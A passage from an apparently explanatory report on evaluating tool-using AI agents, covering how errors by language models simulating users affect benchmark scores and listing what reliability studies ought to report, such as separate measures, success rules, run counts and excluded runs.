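Simulated users add errors too. In ToolSandbox, the language model playing the user invented information or ignored its instructions in about 8% of conversations. The rate was nearly the same with three different agents, so it should not have changed their ranking much. It could still affect the gap between clean and failing conditions, because failures lengthen the conversation and give the simulated user more chances to make errors. Studies also use different models for this role. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes τ-bench tests with Llama 3.1 8B as the user, whereas the original benchmark used GPT-4, so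 the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### What a study should report

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. This prevents a strong result on one measure from hiding a weak one on another, and makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend calculating in advance how many runs the study needs to detect the expected difference.

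For a gap to be interpretable, a study should report at least:

- both scores, not only the difference or ratio, and whether the model, training, prompt, tasks and limits were the same in the two conditions
- the rule for success, including how it treats failed calls, repeated calls and partial completion
- how many faults the agent received per run, and the results both for all runs and for those in which a fault occurred
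- the share of runs with an invalid call, and the success rates with and without one
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with a margin of error for the paired difference
- the limits on steps and retries, how many runs reached them, and how many runs the researchers excluded and why
- separate results for tasks that the agent could complete and tasks where it should have stopped
- the models that played the user and the judge, with error rates from a human check.
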